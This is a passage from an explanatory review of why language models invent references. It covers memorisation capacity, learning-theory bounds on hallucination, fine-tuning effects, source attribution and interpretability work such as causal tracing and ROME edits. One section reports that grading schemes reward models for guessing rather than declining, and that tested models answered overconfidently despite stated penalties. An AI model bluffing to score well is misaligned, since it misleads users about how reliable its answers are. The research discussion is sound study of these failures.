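This is about nine times the number of works on the largest topic in Smith's study. But a real model also uses the same weights for grammar, code and every other kind of fact. It would also need 1,000 exposures to each reference. At 32 tokens per reference, these would take up 2.6 trillion tokens, about a sixth of the 15 trillion in the training collection that Morris and colleagues cite. Most papers are mentioned far fewer than 1,000 times. With 100 exposures each, the number of references the model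 could store drops to 40 million.

Other rare material in the training text further reduces how much a model stores. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li kept 100 exposures to each useful fact but filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies drawn from 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The model learned almost nothing about these people, yet it stored 20 times less of the useful material. The same reduction would cut the estimate above to 2 million references. The loss disappeared when the extra text repeated the same 1,000 people, so the damage came from the variety of the extra text rather than its volume. Scholarly writing has similar variety because it contains many names and numbers that occur only once or twice.

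The figure of 2 million is not a forecast, because the factor of 20 comes from much smaller models trained on one mixture of text. But Llama 3.1 8B behaves like a model that holds far fewer than 80 million, since its confirmed references had a median of 2,419 citations.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found a partial remedy. Starting every useful biography with the same special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare this to starting each web page with its site's name, such as wikipedia.org, which would let a model learn which sites are worth storing.

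### When recall begins

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a model with 44 million parameters throughout its training on invented biographies, rather than measuring only its final capacity. They tested it on unseen sentences about each person, so reciting a memorised sentence would not help.

The model quickly learned which details were common overall, and then its score stayed flat for a long time. On this plateau it could write a plausible biography of anybody, but it had no information about which details belonged to whom. With 300 equally common universities, its loss on the university would be ln 300 ≈ 5.7, the same as for a random guess. It started to link people to their own details only after the plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

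Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to attention, the mechanism by which the network passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The network has to use the tokens of Anya's name to predict her university. Until its attention does this, an error in predicting the university does little to change what the network stores about the name, and learning is slow. The team tested this by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one already past the plateau. The new model had no plateau, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were the bottleneck.

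#### Uneven frequencies

The team then varied how often different people appeared. The nth most common person appeared with a frequency proportional to 1/n^α, so everyone was equally common at α = 0, and the most common person appeared twice as often as the second at α = 1. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. Apparently, the model saw a few people often enough to learn where to find a name, and it could then use the same mechanism for everyone.

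The drawback is that, after the plateau, the model learns more slowly about people who appear less often in the training data. The best results came from training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. For references, this suggests that famous papers may help a model develop the ability to recall references at all, but that they also take up training that obscure papers would need. Tests of how frequency affects recall in finished models can't separate these two effects.

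#### Fabrication appears with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were not in the training text. During the plateau, it assigned probabilities to the possible details according to how common they were, which is the best any model could do for unfamiliar people. As soon as it began to recall details about people in the training text, it also began to give high probabilities to wrong details about unfamiliar people, though it was less confident, on average, than it was about people in the training text.

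In this experiment, the less trained model's guesses reflected its uncertainty more accurately, so the fabrication did not come from a lack of training. The team suggests that fabrication may be a counterpart of recall in current models, but the fact that the two appeared at the same time doesn't prove that one requires the other. Every biography in the training text gave a full set of details, and the model never saw an example of a person about whom nothing was known.

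### Adding facts to a trained model

Experiments with invented people are easier to control, but real facts are less independent of one another. A model can therefore guess some real details it hasn't stored, such as a person's nationality from their surname or a paper's subject from its journal. The models tested are also small. Allen-Zhu and Li report that their results on wording held with up to 1 billion parameters and 20 million people, and that another team confirmed them on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, which is still far smaller than the largest commercial models.

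Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, as in instruction tuning. Several researchers had suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) considered using invented facts but decided against it, because a model might learn them differently from real ones.

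The team used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and questions based on facts from Wikidata. They collected 170 answers to each question and called a fact unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. Then they fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it learned them, it got more of the separate test questions wrong. A simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

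accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the shares of the whole fine-tuning set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. If half the set is known and half is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half scores 40.6%, and one that has learned everything scores 36.4%.

In the most extreme case, the team fine-tuned the model on unknown facts alone until it had learned them all. It then correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had always gotten right before. When the team stopped training after 5 to 10 passes through the set instead of 50, the figure was 95.6%. The test gave no credit for declining to answer, so it measured lost accuracy, which the team used as a stand-in for hallucination.

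Later tests point to two possible causes. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new invented people, it lost much of what it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention showed the same kind of loss. The team concludes that new facts overwrite old ones in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token on its own. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. Overwriting could explain why a model loses an old answer, and this spillover could explain which wrong answer replaces it.

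The studies differ on when the damage happens. It appeared almost immediately in Zucchet's model but only after long training in PaLM 2-S. Model size may explain the difference, since Zucchet's model has only 44 million parameters and therefore little spare capacity. Ordinary chatbot training left Qwen3 30B's references about as accurate as before.

### Knowing a fact without knowing its source

None of this training gives a model a record of where it learned a fact. The document a fact came from is a separate fact, and a model can learn it only if the training text states it. Many pages repeat a scientific finding without naming the paper. In an article with numbered references, the text beside the finding may contain only a number, with the authors and title many pages later.

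Models recall a fact more easily when they were trained on varied wordings of it. Those wordings tend to come from many documents, so the more easily a model recalls a fact, the less sense it may make to ask for a single source. A chatbot that answers a question and adds a reference has to produce both, and it can recall the correct answer but fabricate the reference. Even when the reference is real and supports the answer, the model may have learned the fact elsewhere.

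In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to train a language model to cite the documents from which it learned facts. They made 100,000 documents, each with a few facts about two to four invented people, and gave each document an identifier made from the first three letters of each person's surname. The document about Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on all the documents, then used questions about half of them to teach it to give an answer followed by the document's identifier. Asked where Lora Johnston works, it should answer "Microsoft Teams" and cite "bro-goo-aus-joh".

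The model could not cite documents from the half without practice questions when the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of questions about those documents correctly, and it cited the right document first for 47.3% of those correct answers, or about 42% of all the questions.

The surname in the question reveals part of the identifier, which could have inflated this result. But the model did nearly as well when the team replaced the surnames with random eight-digit numbers, citing the right document for 39.8% of its correct answers. It could not have guessed the numbers, so it must have learned links between facts and documents.

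Khalifa and colleagues compared two ways of repeating facts in training. When they repeated facts across several different documents, the model answered more questions but cited no better. Its citations improved only when they repeated whole documents with the sentences reordered and the identifier unchanged. Extra exposure to a fact taught the model the fact, but learning its source took extra exposure to the fact together with its identifier.

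Repeating the identifier after every sentence added about 80% to the number of training tokens. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text, but the model recalled facts no worse than the same model without identifiers, which answered 80.9% of the questions. Another version added fewer tokens by putting the identifier only at the end, and had the model recite the rest of the document before citing it. This also worked for documents without practice questions and harmed the model's general predictions less, but it made every answer longer.

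Like Xu's search model, this one could produce only identifiers that existed, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such training would reduce fabrication in a model that writes freely. Each fact also had only one source, whereas a fact on a thousand web pages has no single correct identifier, and giving one to every page would take a lot of resources. Khalifa and colleagues suggest labelling only sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia.

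## Why the theory predicts both true and invented statements

The training experiments show what particular models did with particular texts, while learning theory describes what any program must do when it learns from a limited sample, whatever its internal design. One result is that an accurate learner must memorise rare cases. Another is that training a program to predict text well also pushes it to write false statements that resemble true ones. Both results rest on assumptions that hold better for birthdays than for references.

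### Memorising rare cases

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that when many cases are rare, a program must memorise some of them to get close to the lowest possible error. In the standard account of machine learning, by contrast, a program that memorises its examples has failed to learn the general pattern.

He studies classification, such as labelling photographs. The label "bird" covers many species photographed from many angles, and a few of these combinations are common while most are rare. In a sample of n photographs, some combinations appear only once. Such a combination may make up about 1/n of all photographs, in which case another example will probably turn up and the memorised label will be useful, or it may be so rare that it never appears again. The program can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so it does best by memorising every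 label, including those it will never use.

Feldman measures memorisation by comparing two training runs:

memorisation = P(correct after training with the example) − P(correct after training without it)

A program that is right 95% of the time with the example and 10% of the time without it scores 0.85. A sum that the model can work out without the example scores close to zero, as it does on the measure Morris and colleagues proposed.

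The main result puts a price on failing to memorise:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the program gets wrong)

The value of τ depends on the sample size and on how unevenly the cases are spread. In Feldman's example, there are 50,000 kinds of case, the nth most common has a frequency proportional to 1/n, and the program is trained on 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one the program gets wrong adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. With ten equally common labels, a program that memorised none of these single examples would still guess a tenth of them correctly, so its error would be about 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 7 percentage points above the minimum. The minimum is about 15%, because roughly 17% of new cases are of a kind missing from the sample, and even the best program can only guess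 their labels.

Feldman points to privacy-preserving training, which limits how much a program can learn from any one example. In one comparison he cites, models trained this way reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for the same models trained without it. This training also adds noise, which may explain part of the gap. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that it is unclear how far such theorems apply to typical datasets.

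For a language model, the name of an obscure trial's third author is this kind of case. Storing the name lowers the loss on future text only if the paper comes up again, and one mention isn't enough to predict whether it will.

### What calibration means

Feldman's program has to label whatever case it receives. A language model that writes freely also determines what it writes about. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how often such a model should be expected to write something false. Their answer depends on whether the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements to which it gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of its output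 as it does of real text.

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 1 in 10,000, so that together they make up 10% of its output. If they also make up 10% of real text, the model is calibrated for this group. But suppose only 100 of them are true and appear in real text, and the model can't distinguish these from the other 900, which are false. Then 9% of the model's output is false even though its calibration is perfect.

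Kalai and Vempala assumed that the training text contains only true statements and that each document holds at most one arbitrary fact, such as what somebody had for lunch and where. They also assumed that false statements of this kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that every such statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true, so the model has no pattern to go by. They proved that, under these assumptions, a calibrated model writes false statements at a rate at least close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

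### Judging a text and writing one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived a more general result by comparing writing with judging whether a given text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. In the judging task, half the texts are valid ones, sampled as often as they occur in real text, and half are random members of E. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For any model, and any error-free source of training text,

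error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of accepted texts in the model's output and their share in real text.

To prove the bound, suppose the judge accepts k errors. The model gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so their total probability is at least k/|E|. Suppose the judge also rejects valid texts that make up a share r of real text. Then texts the judge would reject make up a share r of the model's output, give or take δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of that share, since each has a probability of 1/|E| or less, and the rest must be errors. The model's error rate is therefore at least k/|E| + r − |V|/|E| − δ. The factor of 2 arises because the judge's error rate is half of k/|E|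 + r, with each half of the test contributing one of these terms.

If a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, a model with no information about it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. As a judge, the model therefore rejects every date. It is wrong about the valid half of the test, so its error rate is 50%. Because it accepts no dates, δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 ≈ 99.7%, and the model writes a wrong date 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

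Ordinary pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted texts too large or too small a share of its output, scaling all their probabilities down or up would lower its loss, so training would move the weights that way, provided the model is flexible enough. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred responses. However, those tests used multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration.

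A model can avoid errors entirely by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by reciting random passages from error-free training text. Neither model contradicts the inequality, because each has a large δ. The reciting model never writes the true statements missing from its training text. If these make up 20% of real text, its δ is 0.2, which cancels the errors that the inequality would otherwise require.

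### Facts that appear only once

A model's training text doesn't directly show how much it leaves out, but this can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing found and I. J. Good published in 1953. The probability that the next example will be new is about the share of examples seen exactly once. This is because an example removed at random would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if it occurred exactly once.

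Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions that have one correct answer, chosen at random, so that no answer gives a clue to any other. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, |E| is 364. If 20% of a billion examples are one-off birthdays, the bound is

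0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 − δ ≈ 18.9% − δ

With ten million examples, the lower bound on the error rate falls to 15.3% − δ, and with 100,000 it is negative, so it sets no minimum. The paper's summary, that a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, leaves out these corrections.

The number of people mentioned once gives an estimate of how often a question will concern somebody whose birthday the training text never gave. The model may have memorised the birthdays of everyone mentioned once, so they aren't necessarily the people it gets wrong. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a program that is useless for writing but almost perfectly calibrated, and it makes errors no more often than the share of one-off facts. Calibration alone therefore doesn't force a much higher error rate in general.

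### Applying the result to references

Kalai and Vempala did not think their result explained invented references. Authors and publishers advertise their papers, and even a paper that nobody cites often appears on a CV, an institution's website and several indexes. They therefore expected few references to appear only once in the training data, and concluded that it is not statistically necessary for a model to invent titles. They suggested limited model capacity as another possible cause.

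Smith's results support them. Apart from δ, the bound depends on the training text, not the model's size. Yet SourceVerify could verify far more of the references from the larger Llama 3.1 models than from the smallest. Meta trained these models on much the same text, so one-off facts can't explain the difference.

The judging inequality also applies to models with limited capacity. If no model of a given size can separate all the real references from the invented ones, every model of that size will make errors in judging, and therefore in writing, however often the references appear in the training data. The singleton bound does not account for a further difficulty. It holds even for a learner that stores a fact perfectly after one exposure, but Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed many exposures.

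One-off references may still matter more than Kalai and Vempala expected. They were thinking of the whole web, but developers train on selections from it and remove duplicates, which turns some repeated facts into one-off facts. The bound also uses the one-off share of mentions, not of papers. Suppose a training text mentions 100 famous papers 81 times each and 900 obscure papers once each. The obscure ones are 90% of the papers but only 900 of the 9,000 mentions, so s is 10%. A model that wrote references in the same proportions would mostly cite the famous papers. When a user asks about a narrow topic, the model is more likely to cite obscure papers, and one-off mentions are far more common among these. Kalai and Vempala extended their bound to separate types of fact, and if a narrow topic counts as a type, its minimum error rate is higher, which agrees with the higher fabrication rates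 on narrow topics.

The assumption that unseen statements follow no pattern fits some bibliographic fields better than others. Surnames and the arbitrary digits of a DOI, like birthdays, mostly follow no pattern. A year or venue is partly predictable from the topic, so a model that has never seen a paper can still guess these fields fairly often. Wikipedia addresses follow a rule, and Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for a model to make errors on facts that follow rules. A reference combines predictable and unpredictable fields, so it is only as reliable as its least predictable one. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect the mixture of correct and invented details that Niimi and Chen found.

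### Is fabrication inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not make hallucination inevitable. The result applies to base models, which have only been pretrained. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says hallucinations are avoidable for this reason. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers using a database and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". This program never hallucinates but is far less useful than a chatbot.

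A model that declines to answer is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, because "I don't know" appears much more often in its output than in real text. Its confidence can still match its accuracy very closely. Most discussions of chatbots use "calibrated" in this second sense, so the claim in the paper's later version that well-behaved models "should be poorly calibrated" is easy to misread.

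Giving up calibration is not enough on its own. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, kept Kalai and Vempala's main assumptions but dropped calibration, and looked only at how much of a model's output lies outside its training text. If every unseen statement has the same small chance q of being true, then on average

false share of output = (share of output outside the training text) × (1 − q)

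If one unseen reference in a million is real and 5% of a model's output consists of unseen references, practically all of that 5% is false. More training text doesn't help unless the model then writes fewer unseen statements. This argument depends mainly on the assumption that every unseen reference is equally likely to be real, which rules out generalisation from the start. The framework also doesn't define truth independently of the source of the training text. It counts a statement as a fact if that source could have produced it, so a correct statement that the source would never produce counts as a hallucination.

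Proofs from computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot do, have more sweeping titles, such as Xu and colleagues' *Hallucination is inevitable*. The standard construction takes a list of models and chooses the correct answers so that every model gets at least one wrong. The correct answer to the first question is something the first model doesn't say, the correct answer to the second is something the second model doesn't say, and so on. This shows that no model can be right about everything. It gives no error rate, doesn't show that the failures occur on questions anybody would ask, and counts "I don't know" as a failure.

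Other theorists study programs that see an endless supply of valid text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under certain conditions, such a program can eventually write new valid text without further errors. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, found that a program can handle more kinds of language if it is allowed to keep making errors forever, even if those errors become vanishingly rare. These results describe what happens as the amount of text grows without limit, and they do not provide an error rate for a model trained on a finite text.

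### Why grading rewards guessing

Models can learn to decline, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they still guess because of the tests developers use to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by declining, so guessing is the best choice however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined use this scoring rule.

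A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. With confidence c and a penalty of L points, the expected score for answering is

c − L(1 − c)

which is above zero only when c is greater than L/(1 + L). For a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 3/4.

| Confidence in the answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
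| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the correct value, 3.

Some tests already penalise wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' index takes off a point for each one, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the scoring rule, which they call an open rubric, so that a model can judge whether to guess or decline. They also want the best-known tests to adopt this, because a few specialised hallucination tests have little influence by comparison.

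For the *Nature* paper, they tried the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. They had each model answer twice and then check whether its two answers agreed, declining if they didn't. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for every model, so a developer who wanted a higher score would have rejected it. When the question stated the rule, the double check improved the score of every model at every penalty. (With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.)

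Without the double check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that a model was correct on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered, although it had been told that answering was worthwhile only above that level. So the models were overconfident, at least on this test. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as stylised and not as a controlled comparison of the models.

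The experiment shows that ordinary grading discourages one method of reducing errors, but not that grading is the main reason models guess. Developers compete on the same public tests, yet Epoch AI found that their models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. A developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, whatever the public tests reward. Three of the paper's four authors have worked at OpenAI, which makes such choices for its own models. A penalty helps only if a model has some usable signal of how likely it is to be right.

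### Errors about facts the model has stored

The singleton bound concerns facts that a model had no chance to learn. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested for errors with a different cause. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled one of them out, and asked models without search to choose between them. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately. In the version that identified the candidates only by name, error rates on 2,925 questions ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. In many of these errors, the model had answered the separate questions correctly.

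In Hu and colleagues' explanation, a prompt activates competing associations, and the model weights each by how often it occurred in training, so a common association can outweigh the one that the decisive fact supports. Their proof assumes that nothing in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two candidates. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and it can't be quite right, because a model that ignored the decisive fact would do no better than always choosing the more familiar scientist, whereas the models usually chose correctly.

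The team found similar errors when it tested models on 500 everyday questions. In each, an obvious option broke a practical constraint in the prompt, so the prompt contained the information the model needed. Error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

In both tests, models chose between given options, so the results are better evidence about how a model picks the wrong real paper than about how it invents one. GPT-5's confusion of the two Yamashita papers could be this type of error. Its weights may have held the right record while a stronger association led it to the other paper. More training text about both papers would not necessarily prevent this.

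## How a stored fact reaches the output

A model has to retrieve a fact as well as store it, as the errors Hu and colleagues reported suggest. Researchers have traced this retrieval for simple facts, mostly in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. Both are much older and smaller than the models behind current chatbots.

### Attention and feed-forward layers

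A transformer holds a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token of the text. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J), and each layer adds two things to each vector:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the network converts the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. With the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it has to predict "Seattle" from the vector for "downtown". Information about the Space Needle must therefore reach that vector through attention, because the feed-forward part processes each token separately.

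*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) compares the feed-forward part to a memory made of many pairs of keys and values:

feed-forward output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Here x is the incoming vector, and each key k and value v is a list of weights. The product x · k is large when x matches the key, and the function f converts this product into the amount of v that the layer adds. The paper conjectures that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely. In the simplest case, a key that matched mentions of the Space Needle would have a value that made "Seattle" more likely.

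### Activation patching

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the vectors that matter to a particular fact. Their method, a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. **Clean run:** the model reads the prompt about the Space Needle, and a program saves every vector.
2. **Corrupted run:** the program adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model will probably get the city wrong.
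3. **Restored run:** the program adds the noise again but puts back one saved vector, at one token and one layer, and the later layers continue from there.

The effect of the saved vector is

effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

In a similar example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.6, that vector's effect would be 0.599, and the vector would evidently carry most of what the later layers need to produce the answer.

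Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 vector for the last token of the subject, such as the end of "Needle", recovered 8.7 points, almost half the loss. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6. Restoring vectors at the end of the prompt had large effects in the last layers, as expected, since the network computes its answer from them.

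Meng and colleagues then restored vectors while keeping the same token's feed-forward outputs corrupted. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers now did little to recover the correct answer, but restoring one from a higher layer worked about as well as before. The feed-forward layers in between must therefore add something the answer depends on, which the vectors from higher layers already contain.

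### From the subject to the answer

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from the subject in a prompt to the answer. They gave GPT-2 XL and GPT-J about 1,200 short prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which that model completed correctly (here with "Apple").

The early layers first gather information about the subject, because a name often consists of several tokens that mean little separately. Pietro Mennea's name, for example, enters the network as "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". To see what the vector at a name's last token contains, researchers took that vector from earlier layers and converted it into token probabilities, as the network does in its final step. For "Iron Man", the highest-ranked tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

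In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words, compared with about 4% for the average of the name's starting vectors in GPT-2 XL. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers reduced the upper-layer share by about 88%, while switching off attention in the same layers reduced it by less than 30%.

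Information about the question, such as "is owned by", reaches the last token next. The researchers found this by blocking attention between chosen tokens over several layers. Blocking the last token's attention to the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking its attention to the subject reduced the probability by up to 60%. This second effect occurred in later layers, so the network uses the question before the subject.

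In the upper layers, attention then extracts the answer from the subject's vector. In GPT-2 XL, the right answer was the top-ranked token in at least one attention output at the last token for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of some 50,000 tokens in the subject's vector, so attention selected it rather than copying the top-ranked token. In 30% of the extractions, the weights of one head, one of several units in an attention layer, already linked the subject to the answer, which means that attention layers store some facts too.

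Attention outputs did not single out the answer in almost a third of the prompts, so this account is incomplete even for short, simple facts. Translating vectors into words is also approximate, especially in the early layers. Because Geva and colleagues used only correct completions, their results don't show what the network does when it has no fact to extract. For a reference, the title might act as the subject and the request for its authors as the question. But the team examined only the first token of each answer, and an author list can be dozens of tokens long.

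#### What later work changed

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) provides evidence that early feed-forward layers are important. In a two-layer toy model, patching gave a higher score to the first feed-forward layer than to the second. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT-type models, but in Qwen-type models, recall depended more on attention than on feed-forward layers. Chen and colleagues' search for neurons behind reference errors covered only the feed-forward layers of a Qwen model, so it may have missed causes in the attention layers.

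*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) replaces the single route with several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer. For example, one mechanism might boost anything linked to the Space Needle and another might boost any city, so "Seattle" would get both boosts. Nobody has shown that references work this way, but if they do, it would help to explain why a model that names the wrong author still gives a surname. The mechanism for the type of answer could work normally while the one for the particular paper contributes almost nothing.

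It is also unclear how feed-forward layers store the facts, as Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*. They write chosen facts directly into such layers without retraining the model. This shows that the layers can hold facts, but ordinary training may arrange them differently.

### Does editing show where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by changing the weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats one weight matrix W in a feed-forward layer as a memory. Given a key k, the matrix returns the value Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the method calculates the key for "Space Needle" and searches for a value v′ that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix to

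W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Multiplying W′ by the old key k now gives exactly the new value v′. C is calculated from the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and it keeps the change small for those keys, so the edit affects other facts less. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the requested answer 22.2% of the time before the edit and 99.8% after.

Successful edits may not be good evidence that the edited layer had held the fact. If it had, edits should work best in the layers where patching finds the largest effects, but Hase and colleagues found no such relationship across 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger patching effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing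 success, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8%.

This was partly because there was little variation to explain, since ROME achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible change at every layer tested except the last. But the team also tried three other editing methods and several other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, and the patching results explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

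The likely reason is that the network gathers information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what the others contribute. A successful edit at a given layer therefore doesn't show that the original fact was stored there, and ROME's success adds little to the patching evidence. Hase and colleagues argue that patching still shows where information about a fact is present while the model runs, but that where best to change the weights is a separate question.

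### Combining two facts

A model can also answer a question by combining facts it learned separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a case of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or recalled that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

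To find out, the team used an attribution graph, a diagram of how features in a model influence one another and the output for one prompt. The method has three main steps:

1. The researchers train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at once, and the texts that activate a feature suggest what it stands for.
2. For a particular prompt, a program calculates how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. It adds error terms for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
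3. The program removes the weak connections, and the researchers group related features by hand.

In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together favour "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both routes.

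Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested its predictions on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but there was little effect on the features that favour naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer named one.

In the most convincing test, the researchers identified the California features that were active when the prompt mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised a sentence about Dallas. Some swaps of this kind needed stronger activation, all of them to places that were not US states.

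The answer "Austin" thus depends on recalled facts, but their combination can be new. Similarly, a model might correctly name the country where a paper's first author worked even if no training text mentioned the paper and the country together, though it would still need to have learned who the author was.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. The graphs also take the model's attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why attention at the last token drew on Dallas. That step is part of the process Geva and colleagues tried to trace.

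Models don't always use the facts they have, either. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that models sometimes answered reasoning questions through shortcuts instead of recalling the facts they needed (*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*). Artificially strengthening recall improved the models' reasoning.

### Do recall and generalisation use different weights?

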